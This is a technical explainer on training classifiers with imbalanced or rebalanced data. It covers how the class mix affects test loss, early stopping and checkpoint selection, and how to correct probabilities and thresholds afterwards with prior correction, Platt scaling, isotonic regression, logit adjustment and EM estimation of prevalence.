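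Errors can also differ between groups of cases. *Rethinking Positional Encoding and Interaction Granularity for CTR Prediction* (2026) reports a recommendation model whose average predicted probability of positive feedback was 46.7%, when the true rate was 37.7%. In one section of the data, with 19% of the test cases, the average prediction was 36.1% and the true rate was 11.6%. That error is almost four times the overall one on the log-odds scale, so no single offset could correct both. Recalibrating the slope and intercept on validation data reduced the model's cross-entropy from 0.578 to 0.547 without changing its AUROC. The model ranked cases better than a competing model, but its cross-entropy was 0.030 higher before recalibration. Recalibrating both models reduced the difference to 0.001.

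### Training loss, test loss and overfitting

Developers often compare training loss with loss on held-out data to detect overfitting. The comparison is misleading if the training data are balanced and the test data are not. Even for a model that performs equally well on new cases from each class, the natural loss differs from the balanced loss by

(0.5 − π)(L₀ − L₁).

When the signal appears in 95% of positives and 20% of negatives, the test loss is higher than the training loss by 0.49 × 0.075 = 0.037, even though the model has not overfitted. If the signal instead appears in 80% of positives and 5% of negatives, L₁ and L₀ swap values and the test loss is lower than the training loss by the same amount.

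In the original worked example, the training loss and the test loss on the original class mix are both 0.325. Yet 88% of that test loss is avoidable, because prior correction reduces it to 0.039. This is far below the training loss, although the model separates the classes no better than before.

A difference in class mix can also hide overfitting. Suppose a model has a balanced training loss of 0.20, and its mean test losses are 0.80 on positives and 0.15 on negatives. At 1% prevalence, the natural test loss is 0.157, which is lower than the training loss and so gives no sign of overfitting. With equal weight on both classes, the test loss is 0.475, more than twice the training loss. The model may have memorised its few training positives, but positives are only 1% of the natural test set, so their high loss barely raises the average.

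The remedy is to compare the two losses at the same class mix, using the uncorrected outputs for both, or to compare L₁ and L₀ separately. The same applies to a training loss calculated with balanced class weights. After SMOTE, a gap can still remain because the training loss includes synthetic positives, which may be easier or harder to classify than real ones.

Weighting the classes equally makes the test loss less precise, because half the weight falls on the few positives. In the worked example, where the test set has 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, the balanced model's loss has a standard error of about 0.033 with equal weights and 0.007 with the natural mix. A gap of 0.03 at equal weights could therefore easily be due to chance, while the gap of 0.275 in the memorisation example would be hard to explain by chance.

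## How the class mix of the validation set affects early stopping

Developers also use validation loss to decide when to stop training and which version of a model to keep. If the validation set's class mix is wrong for this purpose, the loss can be lowest for a version that isn't the best one. In one case below, the loss is lowest near the very start of training.

### How early stopping works

A neural network goes through its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Training loss usually keeps falling, but the loss on new cases tends to fall at first and then rise as the network overfits. Early stopping ends training near the low point. In its usual form, the developer picks a criterion, such as validation loss, and a number of epochs called the patience. Training then follows these steps:

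1. After each epoch, calculate the criterion on the validation set.
2. If the result is the best so far, save a checkpoint and set a counter to zero.
3. If not, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches the patience, stop training and go back to the saved checkpoint.

*Ampe-DB* (2026), a dataset for recognising movements in a Ghanaian game, provides a typical example of early stopping with class-weighted training. Its classifiers train for up to 100 epochs with a patience of 12. The stopping criterion is macro-F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, and validation loss breaks ties.

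Rebalancing changes the length of an epoch, and therefore the number of training steps in a given patience. With the training set of 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, and 50 cases in each step, an epoch has 4 steps after undersampling and 396 after oversampling. A patience of 10 epochs is therefore 40 steps after undersampling and 3,960 after oversampling. *Set Functions for Time Series* (2019), which trained on balanced batches, dealt with this by ending each epoch once the network had seen every majority case once or every minority case three times, whichever took fewer steps. In this example, an epoch would be 12 steps.

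### Balanced and natural validation can choose different checkpoints

A balanced validation set weights the mean loss on positives and the mean loss on negatives equally, while one with a natural mix of 1% positives weights them 0.01 and 0.99. The table shows three checkpoints from an invented training run.

| Checkpoint | Mean loss on positives | Mean loss on negatives | Balanced validation loss | Natural validation loss |
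|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Epoch 10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | **0.300** | 0.251 |
| Epoch 20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.350 | **0.105** |

Balanced loss is lowest at epoch 10 and natural loss at epoch 20. From epoch 10 to epoch 20, the loss on positives rises by 0.25, which at 1% prevalence adds only 0.0025 to the natural loss. The loss on negatives falls by 0.15, which lowers the natural loss by 0.1485. With these changes, the natural loss would be lower at epoch 20 than at epoch 10 at any prevalence below 37.5%, so the two losses can lead to different stopping points even when the positive class is not very rare.

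The class mix also affects how long training lasts. If the loss on the balanced validation set doesn't improve after epoch 10, a patience of 10 would end the run at epoch 20. With the natural validation set, the run would continue because the loss on that set is still falling.

These losses are not enough to tell which checkpoint is better. The network may have memorised its training positives and increasingly scored new positives like negatives. That would raise the loss on positives and lower the loss on negatives, and epoch 20 would be the worse model. But a drop in all the predicted probabilities produces the same pattern. For the model in the worked example that outputs 0.9 and 0.1, subtracting 1 from the log-odds for every case raises the loss on positives from 0.325 to 0.561 and lowers the loss on negatives from 0.325 to 0.182. Natural loss falls from 0.325 to 0.186, although the model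 ranks cases as before.

After balanced training, natural validation loss partly measures how far the outputs have risen above the base rate. Prior correction would remove this excess, so the excess is a poor reason to prefer one checkpoint to another. All three checkpoints in the table also have a higher natural loss than a constant prediction of 1%, which has a loss of 0.056.

### When the untrained model has the lowest loss

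Some developers start a network's output bias, the constant in its final layer, at the log-odds of the base rate. At 1% prevalence this is −4.595. If the rest of the final layer starts near zero, the untrained network outputs about 1% for every case, so it doesn't have to learn in its first steps that positives are rare. This works well for natural data. For balanced data the matching bias would be 0, but a developer who adds rebalancing to an existing program may leave the old value in place.

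The untrained network then has a natural validation loss of 0.056. Balanced training pushes its outputs toward 0.9 and 0.1, which raises its natural loss toward 0.325 even as the network learns to separate the classes and its AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Early stopping on the natural loss would end the run once the patience ran out and return a model that had learned almost nothing.

The natural loss may fall slightly before it rises. In a logistic regression with the signal as its only input, gradient descent first lowers the loss to 0.054, when the outputs are still only about 2.1% with the signal and 1.5% without it. A developer who validates once per epoch may miss this dip. The best recorded checkpoint is then the untrained model, if the developer evaluated it, or otherwise the one from the first epoch.

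If the bias starts at 0, every output starts at 0.5 and the natural loss falls from 0.693 to 0.325 during training. The data and the final result are unchanged, so whether this failure occurs can depend on the starting bias alone. It can also occur when a developer trains a model on natural data and then fine-tunes it on balanced data, because fine-tuning would raise the natural loss from about 0.039 toward 0.325.

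### Four validation criteria

A developer who trains on balanced data can choose among at least four versions of validation loss:

- Balanced loss is ordinary cross-entropy on a validation set with equal numbers of each class.
- Raw natural loss is cross-entropy on natural validation data, using the model's outputs as they are.
- Corrected natural loss uses the same data but first applies prior correction, which here subtracts 4.595 from every log-odds value.
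- Class-weighted loss uses natural data and uncorrected outputs, but weights the cases so that each class counts for half of the total.

The next table applies them to the network that starts at the base rate. Both validation sets have 100 positives, with 100 negatives in the balanced set and 9,900 in the natural one. The standard errors describe how much the trained model's loss would vary between validation sets with these class counts.

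| Criterion | Untrained model | Trained model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced loss | 2.308 | 0.325 | 0.047 |
| Raw natural loss | 0.056 | 0.325 | 0.007 |
| Corrected natural loss | 0.092 | 0.039 | 0.0013 |
| Class-weighted loss | 2.308 | 0.325 | 0.033 |

Only the raw natural loss prefers the untrained model.

Class-weighted loss estimates the same quantity as balanced loss, but it uses all the available negatives. Pimentel, Estévez and Förster (2022), in *Deep Attention-Based Supernovae Classification of Multi-Band Light-Curves*, used it to classify supernovae, some types of which are much rarer than others. They trained on balanced batches and used the weighted loss on an imbalanced validation set to decide when to stop. Each case had a weight of 1 divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of cases in its class. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives,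 each positive would have a weight of 1/200 and each negative 1/19,800, so the weighted sum would be the average of the two classes' mean losses. They also weighted the classes equally in their main results, so the stopping criterion matched their goal.

A class-weighted loss on held-out data can guide other choices besides the checkpoint. *AutoBalance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) calls this loss the balanced risk and minimises it by adjusting the training loss, including its class weights. The method typically took four to five times as long as ordinary training. For developers who care about both ordinary and balanced loss, the held-out loss can also be a blend of the two.

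Some research on many-class problems uses a validation set that is balanced from the start. *Multiplicative Logit Adjustment Approximates Neural-Collapse-Aware Decision Boundary Adjustment* (2024) set aside 20 CIFAR-100 images per class to tune its settings, then made the remaining training data imbalanced by a factor of 100. The most common class had 480 training images and the rarest had about five, compared with 20 each in the validation set. This is possible only because the imbalance is artificial, since few developers with 25 real examples of a rare class would hold out 20 of them.

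### Balanced loss and corrected natural loss can disagree

Balanced loss avoids the untrained-model failure, but it cannot replace corrected natural loss because the two losses reward different kinds of separation. Suppose one checkpoint relies on the signal from the worked example, and another relies on a different signal that appears in 60% of positives but only 0.5% of negatives. Both output the correct probabilities for balanced data.

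| Signal the checkpoint relies on | Balanced loss | Corrected natural loss | Share of natural cases with the signal that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 90% of positives, 10% of negatives | **0.325** | 0.039 | 8.3% |
| In 60% of positives, 0.5% of negatives | 0.432 | **0.034** | 54.8% |

Missing 40% of the positives adds a lot to the loss on balanced data, but on natural data the few false alarms matter more because there are 99 negatives for every positive. If the developer plans to correct the probabilities and use the model where positives are rare, the corrected loss on natural data is the better match. Balanced or class-weighted loss suits a developer who wants both classes to count equally.

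Corrected natural loss assumes that training has shifted the log-odds by the full offset, but class weights may shift a flexible network's outputs early in training and then lose their effect, as Byrd and Lipton found. A fixed correction would then be about right for early checkpoints and too large for later ones, so the criterion would favour early checkpoints for a reason unrelated to how well they rank cases. Re-estimating the intercept at each checkpoint avoids this. In the worked example, re-estimation gives a loss of 0.056 for the untrained model and 0.039 for the trained one.

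Early stopping can also preserve some of the effect of class weights, and in experiments by Wang and colleagues it improved the test accuracy of weighted models. Their validation set had ten cats for every dog, but their test set was balanced, so they chose checkpoints by weighted validation accuracy. Unweighted accuracy would have given cats ten times the weight of dogs.

### Noise when only 100 positives are held out

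*Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) warns that random error in a small validation set can lead to a bad stopping decision. If an early checkpoint has an unusually low loss, later and better checkpoints may not beat it before the patience runs out. The variance of the error is inversely proportional to the size of the set, but when one class is rare, the variance usually depends mainly on the number of positives. Class-weighted loss uses 9,800 more negatives than balanced loss, yet its standard error is only 29% lower. Quadrupling the number of cases in both classes would halve the standard error.

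Raw natural loss looks precise because it barely measures performance on positives. They contribute only 1% of its variance, compared with 96% for corrected natural loss.

The standard errors in the table are on different scales, so it helps to compare each one with the trained model's improvement over the best constant prediction. That improvement is 0.368 for balanced and class-weighted loss, and 0.017 for corrected natural loss. The standard error is 13% of the improvement for balanced loss, 9% for class-weighted loss and 8% for corrected natural loss. The last two are about equally noisy in this example, so the choice between them should depend on the model's intended use.

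Differences between checkpoints are less noisy than the losses themselves, because every checkpoint is evaluated on the same validation cases and tends to have high losses on the same ones. If the losses of two checkpoints on individual cases have a correlation of 0.9 and the same spread as in the worked example, the standard error of the difference is about 0.021 for balanced loss and 0.015 for class-weighted loss. The gap of 0.05 between epochs 10 and 20 would be more than twice either standard error. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors would be 0.047 and 0.033, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

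A balanced validation set should be made by discarding negatives rather than repeating positives. Repeated positives add no information, and if they are copied before the split, copies of the same example can end up in both the training and validation sets.

### Calibration and refinement reach their minima at different epochs

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits validation loss into calibration error and refinement error, which need not improve together even when every dataset has the same class mix. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible recalibration, so it measures how well the model's outputs distinguish the classes. It is the sum of what Kull and Flach call grouping loss and irreducible loss.

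Calibration error and refinement error often reach their lowest points at different epochs. Neural networks commonly become more confident as they learn to separate their training cases. Their predictions on new cases then become too extreme, so calibration error rises while refinement error is still falling. The epoch with the lowest total loss is a compromise that minimizes neither error. Since recalibration after training can remove much of the calibration error, Berta and colleagues argue for choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error and then recalibrating.

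To estimate refinement error, the developer applies temperature scaling to the validation predictions after each epoch. For two classes, this multiplies every log-odds value by one number, chosen to minimise the loss. The developer then keeps the model from the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. This often means training for longer, since in experiments on tabular data the ordinary log loss reached its minimum earliest, on average, of the metrics compared.

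The next table gives the average test loss over ten runs for two image networks, ResNet-18 and WideResNet. Berta and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every final model, so the columns differ only in the method used to choose the epoch.

| Dataset | ResNet-18, ordinary validation loss | ResNet-18, loss after scaling | WideResNet, ordinary validation loss | WideResNet, loss after scaling |
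|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain was about 3% for both networks on CIFAR-100, where accuracy hardly changed, and essentially zero on SVHN. Berta and colleagues also tested gradient boosting and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets. The advantage became clear at about 10,000 cases, with 1,600 of them used for validation. Results on smaller datasets were noisy. At a prevalence of 1%, 1,600 validation cases would include only 16 positives, so a rare class probably needs a larger validation set.

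Temperature scaling alone cannot remove the offset that balanced training adds to the log-odds, because it only multiplies them by a constant, making predictions more or less extreme. In the worked example, the balanced model's log-odds are 2.197 and −2.197, which correspond to 90% confidence, and the signal points to the true class in 90% of natural cases. The best multiplier is therefore 1, and the natural loss stays at 0.325. Early stopping would still choose the untrained model, whose loss stays at 0.056.

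Berta and colleagues note that imbalanced data require an intercept as well as a multiplier. With both, the loss is 0.056 for the untrained model and 0.039 for the trained one, so early stopping correctly selects the trained model. Fitting two numbers to the validation set makes the measured loss slightly too low, but with 10,000 cases the expected effect is only about 0.0001. With a balanced validation set, temperature scaling alone may be enough for choosing the epoch, and the developer can correct for prevalence afterwards.

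Stopping on a ranking measure also avoids the offset, which does not change rankings. *Set Functions for Time Series* stopped training on mortality prediction when the area under the precision-recall curve had not improved for 30 epochs. But ranking measures ignore how far apart the scores are, so a checkpoint that ranks well may not give the best probabilities, even after recalibration. In Berta and colleagues' tabular experiments, one of the two neural networks had a worse final log loss when epochs and settings were chosen by AUROC than when they were chosen by validation log loss.

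### Deciding when to stop and choosing a checkpoint are separate decisions

Berta and colleagues trained every model for the full number of epochs and then chose a checkpoint. Patience-based stopping is harder because the criterion also determines when training ends, and therefore which checkpoints exist. A criterion that works well for comparing the checkpoints of a finished run can still stop a run too soon.

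In 2026 experiments on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200, researchers compared the test score of each run's chosen checkpoint with that run's best test score at any epoch. They expressed the shortfall as a fraction of the best score. The table shows the 95th percentile of this shortfall, so 5% of runs did worse, for networks trained with cross-entropy and tested on macro-F1. C-Loss is a bounded loss that behaves more like a count of errors.

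| Validation criterion | Tabular, full run | Tabular, patience of 20 | Images, full run | Images, patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.312 | **0.335** | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| C-Loss | 0.218 | 0.387 | **0.014** | **0.014** |
| Macro-F1 | **0.171** | 0.434 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

On the tabular data, macro-F1 was the best criterion for choosing a checkpoint from a full run and the worst for deciding when to stop. One likely reason is that macro-F1 changes only when a predicted label changes, so it can stay flat for many epochs while the network is still improving. A patience of 20 was also short for runs of up to 20,000 epochs, and a longer one might have reduced the difference. On the image data, stopping early made no difference to these figures, and cross-entropy was by far the worst criterion under both procedures.

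No validation criterion was best in every case. With patience-based stopping on tabular data, using the same loss for validation as for training gave the smallest shortfalls in macro-F1 and in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predicted and true labels. This held for all three training losses tested. For accuracy, C-Loss was usually the better validation criterion.

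The experiments did not include rebalancing, but if the result for matching losses carries over to rebalanced training, balanced or class-weighted loss would be a sensible signal for when to stop. A developer with enough storage can avoid part of the problem by saving a checkpoint every epoch, training well past the apparent minimum, and then choosing a checkpoint by the criterion that fits the intended use.

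### Lack of direct experiments on the validation mix

None of the studies cited here trains a model on rebalanced data and then uses natural test data to compare a checkpoint chosen with a balanced validation set to one chosen with a natural set. The 2026 experiments varied the criterion but not the class mix, and their tabular validation sets had the same class shares as the data they came from. The two failures above follow from arithmetic, so they can happen, but how often they happen and how much they worsen results in practice are unknown.

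The closest evidence comes from *Dataset balancing can hurt model performance* (2023), which studied a problem with many classes. Its validation and evaluation sets had different class balances, which could have biased the choice of checkpoint. But the checkpoint and learning rate that were best on the validation set were close to the best ones for the evaluation set.

This result is mildly reassuring for developers who care about ranking. The paper's main measures were mean average precision, which reflects how high each class's positives rank, and d′, which measures how well the scores separate each class from the rest. Adding the same number to all the scores for a class changes neither measure. The result therefore gives little reason to trust raw cross-entropy on the natural distribution after balanced training, because balanced training introduces this kind of offset and the offset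 distorts cross-entropy.

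## Correcting probabilities and thresholds after balanced training

The chosen checkpoint's probabilities still fit a population with equal classes. In the worked example, the model outputs 0.9 for cases that are positive 8.3% of the time. The corrections differ mainly in how much data they need from the natural distribution. Prior correction needs only the prevalence in the training data and in the natural population, while refitting the intercept needs a natural sample. Platt scaling and isotonic regression need a larger natural sample that was not used in training. A developer who needs only yes-or-no decisions can move the threshold instead of correcting the probabilities.

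### Prior correction

Prior correction converts each predicted probability to log-odds, adds the log-odds of the prevalence where the model will be used, subtracts the log-odds of the training prevalence, and converts the result back to a probability.

After undersampling, a single formula does the same job. If r is the share of negatives that the developer kept and p is the model's output, the corrected probability is

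rp / (1 − p + rp).

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues derived this version from Bayes' rule in 2015. It is a special case of Elkan's Theorem 2. It is convenient because r can be read from the sampling code. In the worked example, r is 100/9,900 = 0.0101, and an output of 0.9 becomes 0.083. The formula adjusts probabilities to the class mix that the data had before undersampling. If the model will be used on a different mix, the developer needs the log-odds version.

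Both versions assume that the outputs are correct for the rebalanced data and that rebalancing did not change the distribution of inputs within each class. They can therefore fail after SMOTE and overcorrect a flexible model trained with oversampling or class weights.

Ordinary modelling error can also make the corrected probabilities wrong. Suppose a model pulls its predictions toward 0.5 and outputs 0.72 and 0.28 where 0.9 and 0.1 would be correct for balanced data. Prior correction turns these into 0.025 and 0.0039, while the true natural probabilities are 0.083 and 0.0011. The average prediction is then 0.6% instead of 1%, even though the developer used the right prevalences. Comparing the average corrected prediction with the known prevalence is a simple check that can reveal such errors without labels.

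### Refitting the intercept

With a labelled sample from the natural distribution, the developer can estimate the offset instead of calculating it. The developer measures the calibration intercept on that sample and adds it to the log-odds of every later prediction.

Like multiplicative adjustment, this makes the average prediction match the share of positives no matter how far training moved the log-odds, so it suits models trained with class weights or oversampling.

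Estimating the constant from natural cases introduces sampling error. In the worked example, its standard error is 0.10 with 10,000 cases and 0.33 with 1,000, which would include about 10 positives. With 1,000 cases, the 95% interval includes odds that are too high or too low by a factor of almost two. A sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no positives, in which case the constant has no finite estimate. Prior correction is more precise when the developer undersampled at a known rate and the model is otherwise well calibrated.

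The intercept should be refitted on cases that the model did not train on. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted intercepts on the original training data with good results, but they used logistic regression. If a network has memorised its training cases, its average prediction on those cases is already close to the prevalence, so refitting on them would correct almost nothing.

A single constant can't repair predictions that are too extreme or too timid. For that, the developer can estimate a slope as well:

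corrected log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds.

In the worked example, the slope has a standard error of 0.08 with 10,000 cases and 0.24 with 1,000. Correcting with the estimate from the smaller sample could easily make a good slope worse.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to held-out cases with the model's score as the input. John Platt designed it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores can be any real number. Many developers now apply it to predicted probabilities, which assumes that the true log-odds are a linear function of the predicted probability.

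Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2025), in *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling*, showed that this assumption fails for a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly. Prior correction gives the true relation, which is

natural log-odds = ln r + ln(p/(1 − p)).

The correction is linear in the log-odds of the balanced model's output p, but not in p itself. Suppose the prevalence is 1% and a straight line in p gives the correct natural probabilities for outputs of 0.1 and 0.9. For an output of 0.99, the correct probability is 0.5, but the line gives 0.093. Even an output of 1 would get only 0.094. The cases most likely to be positive therefore receive probabilities that are far too low. This error is easy to miss because average calibration is still much better than the uncorrected model's.

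Platt scaling on probabilities works if the model pulls its predictions toward 0.5 in a particular way. Let g be the true probability in the undersampled population, and suppose its log-odds equal k(p − m) for constants k and m. The natural log-odds are then ln r − km + kp, which is a straight line in p, as Platt scaling assumes. Phelps and colleagues note that random forests and boosted trees tend to pull predictions toward 0.5, so the method may suit them, although their errors are unlikely to follow this shape exactly.

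The flaw comes more from the choice of input than from undersampling, because the same procedure would also distort a perfect model trained on natural data. Using the predicted log-odds as the input removes the flaw and turns the method into the intercept-and-slope correction above. For models with more complicated errors, Phelps and colleagues recommend a logistic generalised additive model (GAM), which also takes log-odds as input but replaces the straight line with a smooth curve estimated from the data.

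The paper's 2024 preprint compares these methods in simulations where the true probabilities are known. The next table gives the root mean squared error of the corrected probabilities, in percentage points, for a prevalence of about 2.1% and 100,000 calibration cases. The columns are four invented models: one that is perfect for the undersampled data, two with systematic errors and one with random errors.

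| Correction | Perfect model | Pulled toward 0.5 | Pushed toward 0 and 1 | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | **0.00** | 1.30 | 5.69 | 0.54 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.31 | **0.02** | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.31 | **0.51** |
| GAM on probabilities | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GAM on log-odds | 0.06 | 0.12 | **0.12** | **0.51** |
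| Isotonic regression | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

Prior correction is exact for the perfect model and nearly as good as the best method when errors are random. It does badly when errors are systematic, but the simulated distortions are large. For example, the model whose probabilities are pushed toward 0 and 1 outputs 0.98 where 0.9 would be correct.

The additive model needs many positives. With 100,000 cases at a prevalence of 0.22%, or about 220 positives, its error for the perfect model was 2.5 times that of the straight line on log-odds. With a million cases, the two errors were almost equal. A developer with only 100 positives, as in the worked example, would do better with the straight line or with prior correction.

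A case study in the 2024 preprint trained a small neural network on forest-cover data with 7.1% positives, keeping all the positives and a tenth of the negatives in the network's share of the data. On about 6,400 test cases, the total log loss was 493 with either log-odds method, 500 with prior correction, 519 with isotonic regression and 523 with Platt scaling on probabilities. Learning the correction from data lowered the loss by at most 7 compared with the prior-correction formula, while Platt scaling on probabilities, the wrong input, raised it by 23. These results come from one dataset and one split, so the small differences could be due to chance.

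The correction method can also affect which model a developer picks. In the simulations, after Platt scaling on probabilities, the model whose predictions were pulled toward 0.5 had a lower log loss than the perfect model. Phelps and colleagues advise comparing correction methods by log loss, which separated them more clearly than the Brier score did, and then measuring final performance on a further dataset.

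### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the true probability never falls as the score rises. Its usual algorithm sorts the held-out cases from lowest to highest score and starts with each label, 0 or 1, as its own block. It merges neighboring blocks whenever the first has a higher average than the second, until no such pair remains. Each case's probability is the average of its final block, so six cases with the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score would get the probabilities 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

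The method uses only the order of the scores, so the offset from balanced training does not affect the result. Its error is therefore the same in the first three columns of the table, where the models rank the cases identically.

The example with six cases also shows the method's weakness. A few positives at the top of the list produce a predicted probability of exactly 1, and a long run of negatives at the bottom produces exactly 0. If either prediction is wrong for even one later case, the log loss becomes infinite, so Phelps and colleagues replaced these outputs with 0.99999 and 0.00001 before calculating the loss. Merging also gives different scores the same probability, which can lower AUROC, as it did in Liu's experiments with SMOTE.

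Platt scaling and isotonic regression calibrate probabilities to the class mix of the sample used to fit them. If a developer rebalances the data before splitting off the calibration sample, the resulting probabilities will be well calibrated for a balanced population. Undersampling leaves plenty of unused negatives for calibration, but it normally uses every positive for training, so the developer has to set some positives aside beforehand.

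### Thresholds and the cost of errors

Corrected probabilities need a suitable threshold. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging a case is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing it exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. The best threshold is therefore

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

A threshold of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally costly, but only if the probabilities are correct for the population. After balanced training, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a natural probability of π. Setting t = π in the formula gives

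cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − π)/π.

At a prevalence of 1%, a developer who keeps the default threshold treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In the card-fraud data from the TensorFlow tutorial, the implied ratio is 578. Some applications may justify such ratios, but here they come from the class mix rather than from a judgement about how bad each error is.

In the worked example, the default threshold flags all 1,080 cases with the signal, which produces 990 false alarms and 10 misses. Flagging nobody produces 100 misses. If both errors count equally, flagging nobody is better, with 100 errors instead of 1,000. Flagging the cases with the signal becomes worthwhile once a miss has more than 11 times the weight of a false alarm, because it catches 90 positives but adds 990 false alarms. Above a ratio of 891, flagging everyone is better.

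A developer can apply the right threshold without changing the probabilities. To act on a natural probability of t, the threshold for the balanced model's output should have odds of

t/(1 − t) × (1 − π)/π.

For a treatment threshold of 10% at a prevalence of 1%, these odds are 11, so the equivalent threshold for the model's output is 0.917. The model's output of 0.9 is just below this threshold, just as the corresponding natural probability of 8.3% is below 10%.

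Theorem 1 in Elkan's paper works in the opposite direction. It tells a developer how to change the training data so that an algorithm with a fixed threshold t₀ makes the decisions appropriate to a threshold t. The number of negatives should be multiplied by

t/(1 − t) × (1 − t₀)/t₀.

With t₀ = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the factor is 1/9, which would reduce the 9,900 negatives in the original training set to 1,100, against 100 positives. So even a developer who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should not balance the classes completely. Full balance needs a factor of 1/99, which is right only for t = 0.01.

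Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data as given and setting the threshold afterwards. One reason is that the class mix usually has little influence on how a decision tree splits the data, although it strongly affects pruning, the later step that removes branches. When one class is rare, C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single node that predicts the common class. That is a reason to change the pruning, and Elkan cites experiments that favour little or no pruning when a tree estimates probabilities.

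If a model ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities, the developer can try different cut-offs on validation data with the original class distribution and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Musayev's experiments suggest that this can achieve much of the benefit people seek from SMOTE. With few positives, though, the chosen cut-off depends heavily on chance.

Moving the threshold is not enough when costs vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraud is worth $20, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20, approving a fraud loses x, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of x. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

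(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. If the true probability is 8.3% for both, the bank should approve the $100 payment and refuse the $1,000 one. If it used the balanced model's uncorrected output of 90%, it would refuse both.

### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment, the method of Menon and colleagues for problems with many classes, usually corrects in the opposite direction, from imbalanced training data to balanced test data. The method has two forms, where π_y is the training share of class y and τ is a strength that is normally 1:

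- After training, subtract τ ln π_y from each class's logit.
- During training, add τ ln π_y to each logit when calculating the loss, and leave it out when the model is used.

Suppose a developer uses the second form on natural data in the worked example. The loss adds ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.595 to the model's log-odds. To match the natural log-odds of −2.398 for a case with the signal, the model's own output must be 2.197, a probability of 0.9. The model therefore gives the same probabilities as one trained on balanced classes, even though it was trained only on natural data.

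Logit adjustment is appropriate when every class matters equally. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) used it in a competition scored by macro-F1, which gives each species the same weight. The most common species had 6,472 images and the rarest had five. Someone who needs probabilities for the natural class mix should leave the adjustment out, or keep adding the same term at inference.

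The idea can also help a developer who trains on balanced batches but wants natural probabilities. Adding 4.595 to the log-odds inside the loss trains the model to output the natural log-odds, which need no later correction. Like prior correction, this relies on the model responding fully to the change in class mix.

Combining logit adjustment with rebalancing corrects for class imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy on balanced test data was 45.8% with balanced resampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%.

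The class shares may also misstate how strongly a network favours common classes. On a similar version of CIFAR-100, *Prior2Posterior* reports an accuracy of 47.6% without adjustment, 52.9% after adjusting for the class shares and 53.4% after adjusting for the model's own average predictions on the training data. Adjusting for the class shares therefore gave most of the gain. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) identifies another source of error. When a class has very few training examples, the model may learn poorly what new examples look like, and changing the class shares cannot correct this.

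### When the deployment prevalence is unknown

A hospital may adopt a model without knowing how common the disease is among its own patients. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate the prevalence from unlabelled cases. Their method is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

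1. Correct every prediction for the current estimate of the prevalence, starting with the training prevalence.
2. Take the average corrected prediction as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops changing.

For the 10,000 natural cases in the worked example, the estimated share of positives goes from 50% to 18.6%, then 9.5%, then 6.3%, and settles at 1%. An older method reaches the same answer by solving an equation for the share of positives, π. The model flags 10.8% of cases and is known to flag 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, so 0.108 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), which gives π = 0.01.

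Both methods are unreliable when positives are rare. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated for its training data, the estimated share of positives from 10,000 cases has a standard error of 0.39 percentage points, about the same as from labelling 660 of them and counting the positives. A small error in the model has a larger effect. If the signal appears in 11% of the new negatives instead of 10%, the estimate rises from 1% to 2.2%.

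Saerens and colleagues tested the method with a neural network trained on 500 cases of each class. When the true prevalence was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the equation-based method 18.1%. Correcting with the EM estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true prevalence. They did not test prevalences below 10%, where an error of almost five points would be far more serious. They also describe a likelihood-ratio test for whether the class shares have changed. It detected every change in their simulations and gave no false alarms in ten runs without a change.

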